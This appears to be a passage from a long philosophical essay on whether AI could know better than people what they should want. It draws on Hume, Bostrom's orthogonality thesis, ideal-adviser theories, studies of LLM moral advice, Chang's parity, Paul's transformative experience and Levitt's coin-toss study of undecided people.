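A machine would depend much less on the woman's judgement if it could work out for itself what is worth wanting. Step 4 of the argument, that more intelligence gives better decisions, depends on something like this whenever a decision involves choosing ends as well as means. A more intelligent machine can find better ways of getting people what they want, but whether it would also know better what they should want is a separate question. Philosophers debated versions of that question long before computers existed.

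### Hume's two claims

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume made two claims that people often treat as one. The first is about motivation. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", by which he meant desires as well as emotions. A man can use reason to work out that his house is on fire and that the window is open, but he has no motive to climb out unless he wants to live or avoid pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains how Hume applied this to morality. He argued that moral distinctions can influence what people do but reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. On this view, a rational being without feelings could not understand the difference between virtue and vice.

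Millican (2023), in *Hume*, warns that people often misread the remark about slavery as meaning that reason is powerless. Hume thought that reason often changes what people want by correcting their beliefs. If the woman with the job offer wants to move because she thinks the distant city has mild winters, she will lose that desire when she learns that the winters are harsh. A well-informed machine could change many desires in this way.

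Hume's second claim is that we can't deduce what ought to be from facts alone. He noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Suppose a machine establishes that if the woman moves, her sick father will have nobody to drive him to hospital. It doesn't follow that she ought to stay. For that she needs another premise, such as that she ought not to leave her father without help for the sake of a pay rise. That premise already contains an "ought", so she can't deduce it from more facts about hospitals, cars and salaries.

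This gap between "is" and "ought" is real, but it doesn't show that there are no moral truths or that nobody can know them. In 1989 the philosopher Charles Pigden pointed out that, trivial cases aside, nobody can deduce a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, yet biologists know plenty about hedgehogs. The gap does show that anyone who arrives at an "ought" either started with one or got it by some means other than deduction from plain facts. A machine therefore can't close the gap just by collecting more data.

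The claim about motivation matters even less for advice, because it is about what moves an agent to act. A doctor who smokes can give sound advice about smoking. Likewise, a machine that correctly identified what the woman ought to do could help her even if this had no effect on its own goals.

### Reason as a tool for any goal

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI research, agreed with Hume about reason. In his 1983 book, quoted by Smus in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, he called reason "wholly instrumental" and said that it "cannot tell us where to go". He began to form this view as a student. Spender (2024) reports in *Simon and Knight* that Simon wrote an undergraduate paper on how the city of Milwaukee divided scarce funds between competing aims, and realised that people's values determined what the facts meant for the decision.

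Simon argues that reasoning needs premises. To choose what to do, a person needs values to pursue and facts about the world. She can defend one value by deriving it from another, but then that one needs defending too, and eventually she has to take some value as given.

Simon illustrated this with an unpleasant exercise, reproduced in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022), in which the reader goes through Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing for a debate. Many of its factual claims are false, and much of the Nazi programme collapses without them. But even if the reader grants those claims for the sake of argument, Hitler still cares only about the German people and thinks any violence against others is justified if it helps them. A reader who believes that outsiders have rights disagrees with him about values, and Simon saw no obvious way for better facts or reasoning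 to resolve that disagreement. He thought people were protected against Nazism mainly because they held different values and factual beliefs.

Simon's argument about premises applies to facts too, as he acknowledged. The woman can't work out what a flat costs in the distant city by reasoning alone, but she can find out by looking at listings. The argument therefore leaves open whether there is evidence for values, as observation provides for facts. Some philosophers think that considered moral judgements are such evidence. The judgement that it is wrong to torture someone for fun seems at least as certain as most observations. Sceptics answer that two people who disagree about a rent can check the same listing, whereas people with different upbringings may keep disagreeing about duties to parents however long they think about them.

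Nick Bostrom applied the instrumental view to possible minds. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one the agent pursues as an end rather than as a means. A search for good plans can serve any purpose. A program that finds the quickest route home can find the ugliest one just as efficiently if a programmer replaces minutes with a score for scenery. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

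He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about motivation. Even if some beliefs can move people to act by themselves, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

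The thesis is about what is possible, which is much weaker than a prediction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for concluding that hostile AI is likely because it is possible. Nothing in Hume, Simon or Bostrom shows that machines will have bad goals. A superintelligent machine whose goal is what is best for the woman is as possible as one whose goal is making paperclips. But if the thesis is true, a machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee that its goals are good. Someone who recommends it as a guide to how to live needs evidence about how its developers trained it and what it does as a result, which a score on a puzzle benchmark doesn't provide.

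### Ways an end could be mistaken

The instrumental view was not always the usual one. *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions* contrasts it with Aristotle's view that a fully rational person uses practical wisdom to choose her ends well and also finds effective means to them. Several modern philosophers agree that reason can criticise ends. If they are right, a better reasoner might find better ends.

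Sam Harris defends a scientific version of this idea in his 2010 book *The Moral Landscape*. He first imagines a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. If the word "bad" means anything, he says, that world is bad, and any change that reduces the misery is an improvement. Because facts about brains and the world determine which changes reduce it, he concludes that there are right and wrong answers about how to live, and that science can in principle find them. He compares the possibilities to a landscape with peaks of well-being and valleys of suffering, and allows that there may be many peaks.

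Critics reply that no experiment has shown that well-being is what matters, so Harris has assumed an "ought" from the start. He answers that every science has starting points it can't prove. Medicine assumes that health is worth having, and nobody thinks doctors must justify this before they treat anyone. That is a good answer to someone who claims not to see what is wrong with universal misery. It is less help to the woman with the job offer, who already agrees that well-being matters and wants to know whether a life with more achievement and fewer friends would contain more of it. A scientist could measure how satisfied people feel in each sort of life, but that would assume that well-being is a feeling of satisfaction, and someone who would rather do important work than feel satisfied could reasonably object.

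Immanuel Kant, by contrast, argued in 1785 that reason itself requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. If the woman planned to get the job by lying about her qualifications, she could not will that everyone do the same, because employers would stop believing applicants and the lie would no longer work. Kant thought that, whatever she wants, reason also requires her to treat other people as ends and never merely as means.

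The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard went further in 1997 and argued that the instrumental view cannot stand on its own. Suppose a man says he wants to save for a house but spends all his money on clothes. If his ends are whatever he pursues, then clothes were his end and he has made no mistake. To say that he failed to take the means to his end, we have to suppose that he had a reason to pursue the house even though he didn't pursue it. A follower of Hume can reply that a strong, lasting desire for the house is enough to give him that reason. Still, Korsgaard's argument makes it harder to treat reasoning about ends as more mysterious than reasoning about means.

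Even if Kant was right, his tests would not settle most private choices. Under them, the woman may not lie on her application, but she can honestly accept the job or turn it down. Kant thought people have duties to develop their talents and to help others, but he left them a good deal of freedom over how and how much to do so.

Derek Parfit's best-known example of an irrational end, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, is a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his future experiences in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he feels and minds pain as much as on any other day. But if he is deciding on a Sunday when to have an operation, he will choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest discomfort on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays and makes no mistakes about what will happen, but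 Parfit still thought that his preference was irrational.

Bostrom does not dispute this, but replies that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and so very intelligent in the instrumental sense, even if he is insensitive to some objective reason. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2009 that the man would not be irrational at all. She thought that if we imagined in detail a person who really and consistently had this pattern of concern, he would seem very strange rather than mistaken.

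If Parfit is right, reason can rule out some ends, such as indifference to Tuesdays, and machines might help people examine more ordinary ends of this kind. A woman of 30 might save nothing because she feels no concern for herself at 75. A machine could prompt her to consider whether anything except the date makes those years matter less. She may doubt that she will live that long, which would be a reason, or she may never have thought about it. But if reason rules out only ends of this kind, it leaves nearly all the ends that people disagree about.

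### What a better-informed self would want

Another group, the ideal-adviser theories, starts from what a person would want if she had better information. These theories appear to support the case for AI more than any of the others.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. So Lonnie can be wrong about his own good, even though it depends on what he himself would want if fully informed.

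Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual situation, which may differ from what that version would do herself. Smith discussed a man who has just lost at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm, fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave the court, because the angry man might not be able to control himself at close range. Smith also expected that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things for the same circumstances.

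On Railton's theory, a person's good is what she would want with full information. A machine might have read thousands of accounts of moving to a distant city when she has read two, but judging her good also requires knowing how she would respond to all that information, and other people would respond differently. Her motivation still sets the standard, so the machine has to infer what she would value if she were fully informed. That version of her will never exist, so nobody can compare the machine's prediction with her answer.

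There may also be more than one answer. David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 questioned whether a single person could have full information about all the lives open to her. To know what a life is like, she might have to live it, and living it would change how she saw the others. A version of the woman who tried the distant city first might find her old life dull when she came back to it, while one who started among her friends might find the city cold. If the two give different advice, somebody has to decide which is better placed to judge. A machine could simulate both in more detail, but that would not settle which to believe. Rosati also asked why a person should accept the wishes of a version of herself whom that knowledge had changed so much.

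A defender of the theory can say that nobody needs such extreme versions in practice. The woman could spend a week in the city and talk to people who moved there, and she would be better placed to decide than she is now. A machine could arrange the visit, find the people and suggest what to ask them. It would give her information and let her respond, which relies on her judgement instead of replacing it.

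### A machine that reflects on its goals

Most of these theories concern what reason could discover about goals. A dispute from 2021 is about whether a very capable machine would question its own goals.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which means human abilities and more, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

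People with general intelligence can step back from what they are doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a Go-playing machine so capable that it considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Such a machine must think well beyond the board, and they see no principled reason why it could think about bribery but not about whether some things are more important than winning. They argue that a machine general enough to take over the world is also general enough to question its goals. They accept that a narrower machine, powerful but unreflective, could still do great damage.

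In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent machine could consider such thoughts but would not have to accept them. An intelligent machine avoids false beliefs as well as finding true ones, so making it cleverer would not lead it to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. To decide whether one goal is better than another, it would use its current goal as the standard. If somebody asks a paperclip-maximising machine to consider protecting ecosystems instead, it will work out which policy leads to more paperclips. It would change its goal only in unusual situations, such as if a stronger machine promised it a mountain of paperclips for changing and threatened to destroy it and every paperclip it came across if it refused.

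Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that the machine has no standard except its own goal. It would fail if three things were true together:

1. There are objective moral truths, a view that philosophers call moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that discovers them will act on them.

He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds. Someone who gives the first claim a 70 percent chance, and each of the other two a 70 percent chance if the ones before it are true, should give all three together only about a 34 percent chance.

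*The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, then a large part of Bostrom's graph is impossible. Bostrom's answer, from 2012, was that a machine might be superb at choosing means and still lack some other faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully. This protects his thesis but counts against step 4 of the argument for letting machines decide. If good judgement about ends takes a separate faculty, then evidence that machines are more intelligent than people, in the sense of being better at reaching goals, does not show that they have that faculty.

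Müller and Cannon are right that machines need not be like the paperclip maximiser, though Bostrom's examples can obscure this. LLMs already produce long and often sensible discussions of which goals are worth having. Whether making them more intelligent brings their conclusions closer to the truth, if there is one, is still an open question. Häggström's third condition hardly matters for an adviser, because the woman needs a machine that discovers what is true and reports it honestly, whether or not the machine acts on it.

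### How anyone could recognise a moral discovery

In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent leaned the other way. Suppose that moral truths exist and that a machine discovers a surprising one. It tells the woman that adult children have no special duties to their parents, and that her father's illness should count no more with her than a stranger's. She has to decide whether the machine has discovered a moral truth or is faulty.

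No later event will show whether she had a duty to her father, but she could test the machine on moral questions whose answers she feels sure of. If it agrees with her on 95 out of 100, that is some evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong. But a machine that had merely learned to repeat common opinion might also score 95, and the agreements don't show whether she or the machine is mistaken about the other five. If she trusted only machines that always agreed with her, she could never learn from one that she was wrong.

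Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that people have no independent way to check who is good at moral judgement, whereas they can check who is good at predicting the weather. She thought this was a problem for moral realists in particular, because if there are moral facts, one would expect some people to be better than others at finding them, and expect to be able to tell who they are.

The woman could ask for an argument instead of a verdict. People have sometimes changed their moral views for reasons they could examine. Opponents of slavery showed that its defenders relied on false claims about the people they enslaved and denied others the freedom they demanded for themselves. A machine could point out similar mistakes and inconsistencies in the woman's thinking, and she could check each one. Mathematicians similarly verify proofs they could not have found.

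Moral arguments are harder to check than proofs, however. Their premises are often claims like "distance makes no difference to what people owe each other", which sounds plausible until it leads to an unexpected conclusion. If a series of plausible steps ends with the conclusion that she owes her father nothing special, she can accept the conclusion or decide that one of the premises was wrong. Logic only rules out keeping all the premises and rejecting the conclusion, so she has to judge whether she is more sure that the premises are true or that the conclusion is false.

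### Taking a machine's word for it

A person might not want to check an AI's verdict. Deference means adopting a belief or verdict because a source gave it, without understanding the reasons. People often defer about medicines and train times, and few would criticise them for it. Whether they should defer about right and wrong is more controversial.

In an example Alison Hills gave in 2009, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor might now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to work out what to think about a similar case. Hills thinks people should aim for this understanding, partly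 because a person who does the right thing only because someone says it is right isn't responding to what makes it right. Also in 2009, McGrath noted how odd such deference seems when the person already knows all the relevant facts and takes only the moral verdict from someone else. She argued that this oddness would be puzzling if morality were a matter of fact like any other.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 by arguing that it reduces the risk to others. He imagines a person deciding whether to support a war, who has a friend with more reliable judgement about such things. If the person follows his own opinion, he is more likely to support something terrible. If he would be wrong 20 percent of the time and his friend 10 percent, he would make about ten more mistakes in a hundred such decisions by relying on himself, and most of those mistakes would harm other people. Enoch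 agrees that moral understanding is valuable, but thinks a person should not endanger others to gain it.

Enoch's argument is convincing where its conditions hold. If the woman had good evidence that a machine was better than she is at judging whether leaving would wrong her father, it would be self-indulgent to ignore its answer because she preferred to work out her own. But McGrath's doubts about identifying moral experts suggest that such evidence may be hard to get. The woman's own later opinion could partly substitute for it. If she keeps changing her mind in hindsight, and each time comes to agree with the machine's original answer, she has some reason to trust it next time. This reason is weaker if she may have changed her mind because of her conversations with the machine.

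The argument also concerns the risk of wronging people, which is only part of most private decisions. Whether she would find the new job worthwhile, for example, is a question that involves no risk to anyone else. Even where deference is reasonable, a verdict without reasons may soon be out of date. If the machine tells her that she may leave and her father's condition then gets worse, she needs to know what the verdict depended on. If it depended on his having a neighbour who could drive him to hospital, she can see what would change it. Without the reasons, she has to go back to the machine each time something happens.

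### What moves people who read moral advice

People who ask an LLM for moral advice get reasons along with the verdict, and readers tend to think highly of those reasons. In one study, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed nearly 300 American adults ten pairs of passages about moral wrongdoing, with one passage in each pair written by GPT-4 and the other by a person. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, participants who did not know the source rated the AI's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, notes that undergraduates wrote the human passages and, as its title indicates, attributes the result to style.

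*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set a much higher standard by comparing advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants rated the answers to 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

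Some researchers draw large conclusions from results like these. In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Falk quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who says that the moral reasoning of LLMs is "way better" than an average human's. The participants had no list of correct answers, so their ratings measure how good the advice seemed to them. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the expertise "perceived". Hagendorff may be right, and newer models probably write even better advice, but the ratings are evidence of real quality only as far as ordinary readers can recognise good moral advice. Readers who can recognise it have less need of a moral expert.

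Other experiments tested whether advice changes people's minds. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, first asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then gave participants a similar dilemma, along with advice for or against the sacrifice. According to bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, 767 people took part. Their judgements shifted towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* adds that 80 percent of them believed the advice would not influence them, but only 67 percent believed this of other people.

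The advice went both ways on the same question, so if the question has a right answer, at least some of the advice was wrong. It still swayed participants. To test whether people weigh the arguments in such advice, the same three researchers ran a larger experiment, *Justification optional*, with 1,269 participants. Some saw advice with reasons and others saw only the verdict. Some believed the adviser was a chatbot and others believed it was a human moral adviser. Participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whichever adviser they believed it came from.

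The reasons made no detectable difference, and in the earlier experiment the source made little difference. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful dilemma may welcome any advice as a way out. These results are in some tension with what people say about whom they trust. In 2025 Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people rated human moral advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones even when the advice was identical.

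These experiments used brief, imaginary dilemmas about strangers, and participants had nothing to lose. A woman thinking about her own father would probably argue back. Reasons also seem to matter more on questions of fact. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an LLM that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

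Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that people can safely consult a machine about goals because they will judge its reasons for themselves. If the woman asks whether it would be wrong to leave, she may feel that the reasons persuaded her when the verdict alone would have done so. As a precaution, she can write down her own view before she asks, then ask in a new conversation for the best case on the other side. If both answers seem convincing, she does not yet know which is right, and she can start by working out which premise she would have to give up to reject each one.

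## Choices that existing preferences do not settle

Suppose the woman with the job offer has good forecasts, has answered every question about her values honestly, and is satisfied that she would wrong nobody by leaving. She may still find that neither option seems better. The two may be exactly equal, in which case she could toss a coin, or one may be better without her knowing which, in which case a machine might work it out for her. Philosophers have described two kinds of decision in which neither may be true, because the person has no settled preference to discover. In the first, the options are good in such different ways that neither is better overall. In the second, making the choice changes the values by which the person will judge it.

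### Two careers and a thousand dollars

In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) asks readers to imagine a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made the legal career the better choice.

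With A for the legal career, A+ for the same career with the extra money and B for the philosophical career, the argument runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. It is a problem for the expected utility formula, which gives every outcome a single number. If neither of two numbers is larger, they are equal. But if U(A) = U(B) and U(A+) is greater than U(A), then U(A+) is greater than U(B), which contradicts the third premise. A range of weights, like the one a program might report for the woman, works better here, because after a small pay rise staying can still score higher at one end of the range and moving at the other.

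Several philosophers have concluded from such cases that the options can't be compared at all. Chang disagrees. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. Imagine a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on all the way to Michelangelo. Chang concludes that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation parity.

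### Ignorance or vagueness

A sceptic can say that one career is better and the person choosing doesn't know which. Someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is higher still won't be able to tell after one of them gains a metre, but that doesn't mean the heights are on a par.

Chang replies with a case in which a person seems to have nothing left to find out about her own taste. She tries a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee.

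Chang accepts that people have no such authority over which career would be better, so she also describes an appointments committee that compares two philosophers only on the talent they have shown in their writing so far. Nobody has to predict anything. The members read everything, take advice and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. In Chang's view, they then have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. This is persuasive for the committee, but the woman can't examine her future life in the distant city as the committee examines a file. In her case, it remains a serious possibility that one option is better and she doesn't know which.

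Another rival explanation is that "better" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and some men are borderline cases. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that hard comparisons are borderline cases too. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's line of sculptors probably repeats the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who accepts this at every step ends up calling a single grain a heap. The claim that one small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable also seems true at each step, but applying it along the whole line may likewise lead to a false conclusion.

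Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness. She replies that people can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If they agree to call a certain man bald, they have nothing of substance left to argue about. But if the woman stipulated that "better" meant "better paid", she would still wonder whether to go. A defender of the vagueness view could answer that she keeps wondering only because her life matters more to her than whether a man counts as bald.

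Philosophers have not resolved this dispute. If the woman doesn't know which option is better, a better-informed machine might be able to tell her. If the options are on a par, incomparable or a borderline case, more information about them won't put one ahead, unless it shows that she had misjudged them.

### Committing to an option

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) describe Chang's advice for such cases as the exercise of a normative power, a power to create reasons. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat, for example, creates a reason to feed it. Chang thinks people can do something similar on their own. If the woman commits herself to the city where her friends live, she gives herself a reason to stay that she didn't have before. On Chang's view she can do this only when her other reasons leave the options on a par, so she can't make a plainly worse job worth taking just by committing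 to it.

But a person who can create a reason at will can presumably also cancel it at will. Nobody can hold the woman to a commitment she made to herself in the way a neighbour could hold her to a promise. There may also be a less mysterious explanation for what she gains by committing. If she decides to stay, she might buy a flat and join a choir, which would give her ordinary reasons to turn down the next offer. If she decides to move, she would acquire similar reasons in the other city. A machine could predict both sets of reasons, but she could not work out from those predictions whether to stay or move.

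Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that fully autonomous robots can't exercise normative powers. They also point out a more practical difficulty, that parity, unlike equality, doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. The better-paid legal career and the original one are each on a par with the philosophical career, yet the better-paid one is better than the original. A program that treated parity as a tie might swap the better-paid legal career for the philosophical one, then swap that for the original legal career, leaving its user $1,000 worse off.

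In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes help from machines with choosing a school or a career, and with deciding whether to marry and have children. She also expects developers to keep building machines that make choices for people. She wants those machines to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and to bring in a human to help make them. She thinks nothing about uncertain, incomparable or vague options rules out a machine tossing a coin between them, but that it may never settle a hard choice that way. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she now leads a project to build this idea into AI systems, with a grant from a British public research funder.

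Responding to an earlier column of hers, the education writer Stephen Downes objects that deep-learning systems don't assume a decision has only two possibilities, and that they weigh many complex ones, as people do. But a system can weigh a hundred considerations and still add them up into one score per option, and then the result will always be a winner or a tie. An LLM doesn't have to produce scores and can easily write that two careers are on a par, but it is difficult to get it to write this only when it is true.

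A model could use the small-improvement argument as a rough test. It could ask the woman whether another $1,000 a year would settle the matter and, if not, what she would still like to find out. She might want to know how often she could get home to see her father, which suggests that her indecision comes partly from missing information and that the model should look up the trains. If nothing comes to mind, the options may be on a par, though she may just not have thought of the right question.

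### Choices that change the person choosing

Parenting guides advise people to decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like for them. L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that nobody can make the decision rationally on that basis.

L. A. Paul starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it gives a person knowledge that, in practice, she can get only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it greatly changes what it is like to be that person, for example by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks that having a child is transformative in both ways for most people.

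To choose by expected utility, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome. If the value of having a child depends on what parenthood will be like for her, and she can't know that until she is a parent, she has no rational basis for assigning one. Some rules for choosing under ignorance, such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't need probabilities, but they still need values for the outcomes. A diner who has eaten good and bad fish can use that rule to choose steak over an unfamiliar fish dish, but he can't use it on Vegemite if he has never tasted anything like it. Paul doesn't say that it is wrong to have children, or wrong not to. A couple who want an heir, or help on the farm, can choose rationally for that reason.

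A person may not need to know what an experience is like before she can put a value on it. She can treat the value as uncertain and estimate how likely each possibility is. Suppose Sally doesn't know how much she would value parenthood, but knows that it was worth 9 to 70 percent of people like her and 3 to the other 30 percent. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3, or 7.2. If her life without children would be worth 6, she should have the child.

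Paul replies that the averages available in 2015 were discouraging. In many studies, parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than other people, although one study found that fathers were more satisfied. Someone who trusted such averages would have to stay childless even if, like Sally, she had always believed that a child would make her happy. If the averages had favoured parenthood, Anne would have to have a child, even though she has always expected to be miserable as a parent. Paul finds this way of choosing bizarre. On more detailed predictions, she says that researchers did not yet know which traits make someone a happy parent, and she suspects that more data would help only so far.

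Better data would weaken her reply, because a model can include Sally's longing for a child among the facts about her and use data on how parents who had the same longing turned out. This would give Sally some evidence to reason from, although people who have children differ in many ways from those who don't, which makes their outcomes hard to compare. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”*, stands by the view he first wrote about in 2013 that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child.

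### Whose values count

Data about other parents can help Sally with what she doesn't know. The data help less with how her values may change, because she then has to decide which values to use when judging the outcomes.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew met this problem when he was deciding whether to adopt. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, explains that he came to think of himself as a group made up of past, present and future selves with different values. His proposal, from a book with the same main title, is to score each outcome by a weighted average of what the selves in it think of it. Leaving out past selves, and writing a for the weight of the present self:

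U(outcome) = a × U(now) + (1 − a) × U(later)

Suppose a man gives a childless life 7 and life as a parent 4. If he stays childless, he will still give that life 7, so it scores 7 whatever weight, a, he puts on his present values. If he has a child, his values will change and he will give parenthood 9. Parenthood then scores 4a + 9(1 − a), or 9 − 5a, which is more than 7 only if a is below 0.4. A machine might one day predict the 9, but no observation of him or of other parents could establish the right value of a. Pettigrew spends half the book on how to set such weights. The method also assumes that a 9 means the same to the later self as to the present one, and the same problem arises in comparing two people's scores.

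A natural way to judge a machine's advice is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they took it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a similar test for governments that nudge citizens towards certain choices. If the choice changes people's values, they may approve of the nudge only because the choice has changed them. If one app steered undecided users towards having children and another steered them away, both companies might truthfully advertise that nearly all their users were glad of the advice.

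### Learning to care about something new

Paul and Pettigrew both describe a person who faces a decision at one moment. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people more often change their values gradually, and partly on purpose. She calls this aspiration in her 2018 book. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) explains it as working to care about something that one only partly understands so far. A student might take a class in classical music because she suspects it is worth loving, though it bores her now. She can't yet give the reason she will have once she loves it. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she has not fully grasped.

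Callard applies this to parenthood. On her view, as Thomason describes it in *Aspiration*, people spend time with other people's children, read and imagine before they become parents, and the decision to go ahead is one step in a longer change. Paul could reply that looking after a nephew is too unlike raising one's own child to teach Sally what she needs to know. Callard's account seems to fit a career or a religion better than a first child, because a person can try an apprenticeship or attend a few services and then stop.

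Wolfson's *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* criticises Callard for describing people who have no real desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. Many music students simply enjoy some of the music and want more. But even if ordinary enjoyment drives much of how a student comes to value music, her values are still forming while she acts on them. A machine could predict that she will love opera in three years and suggest where to start, but she would still have to listen to opera to come to love it.

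### What happened when undecided people tossed a coin

For the coin-toss experiment in *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt recruited people who couldn't make up their minds. Before the toss, they rated their happiness and said how likely they were to make the change they were considering. He surveyed them two and six months later, along with friends or relatives some of them had named. He had 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 762 about moving.

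On important decisions, people whom the coin told to change were about 11 percentage points more likely to do so. To estimate what changing did for them, Levitt compared everyone the coin had told to change ("heads") with everyone it had told to stay as they were ("tails"), and scaled up the difference in their happiness:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

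After six months, the estimated effect for important decisions was 2.15 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. That corresponds to a gap of only about 0.24 points between the two groups, which Levitt attributes entirely to the extra people who changed. He describes the scale as having ten points in one place and seven in another, but ten is probably right because the average answer across all questions was above 7. After two months, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

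The estimated effect after six months also varied with the decision. It was 5.2 points for quitting a job and 2.7 for ending a relationship, both with wide margins of error. The estimates for moving and for having a child were too imprecise to show whether the change helped or harmed. The experiment therefore gives little direct guidance to the woman with the job offer and none to Sally.

Many participants were fans of *Freakonomics*, the economics series Levitt co-created, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Levitt received 13,935 surveys after two months and only 8,159 after six, partly because the experiment ended before some were due. People who had followed the coin toss were somewhat more likely to respond. The formula also assumes that the toss affected happiness only through what people did, but someone assigned by the toss to stay in a bad job may have felt worse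 because of the result itself. The estimate applies only to people whose decisions the coin changed, about one in nine for important decisions.

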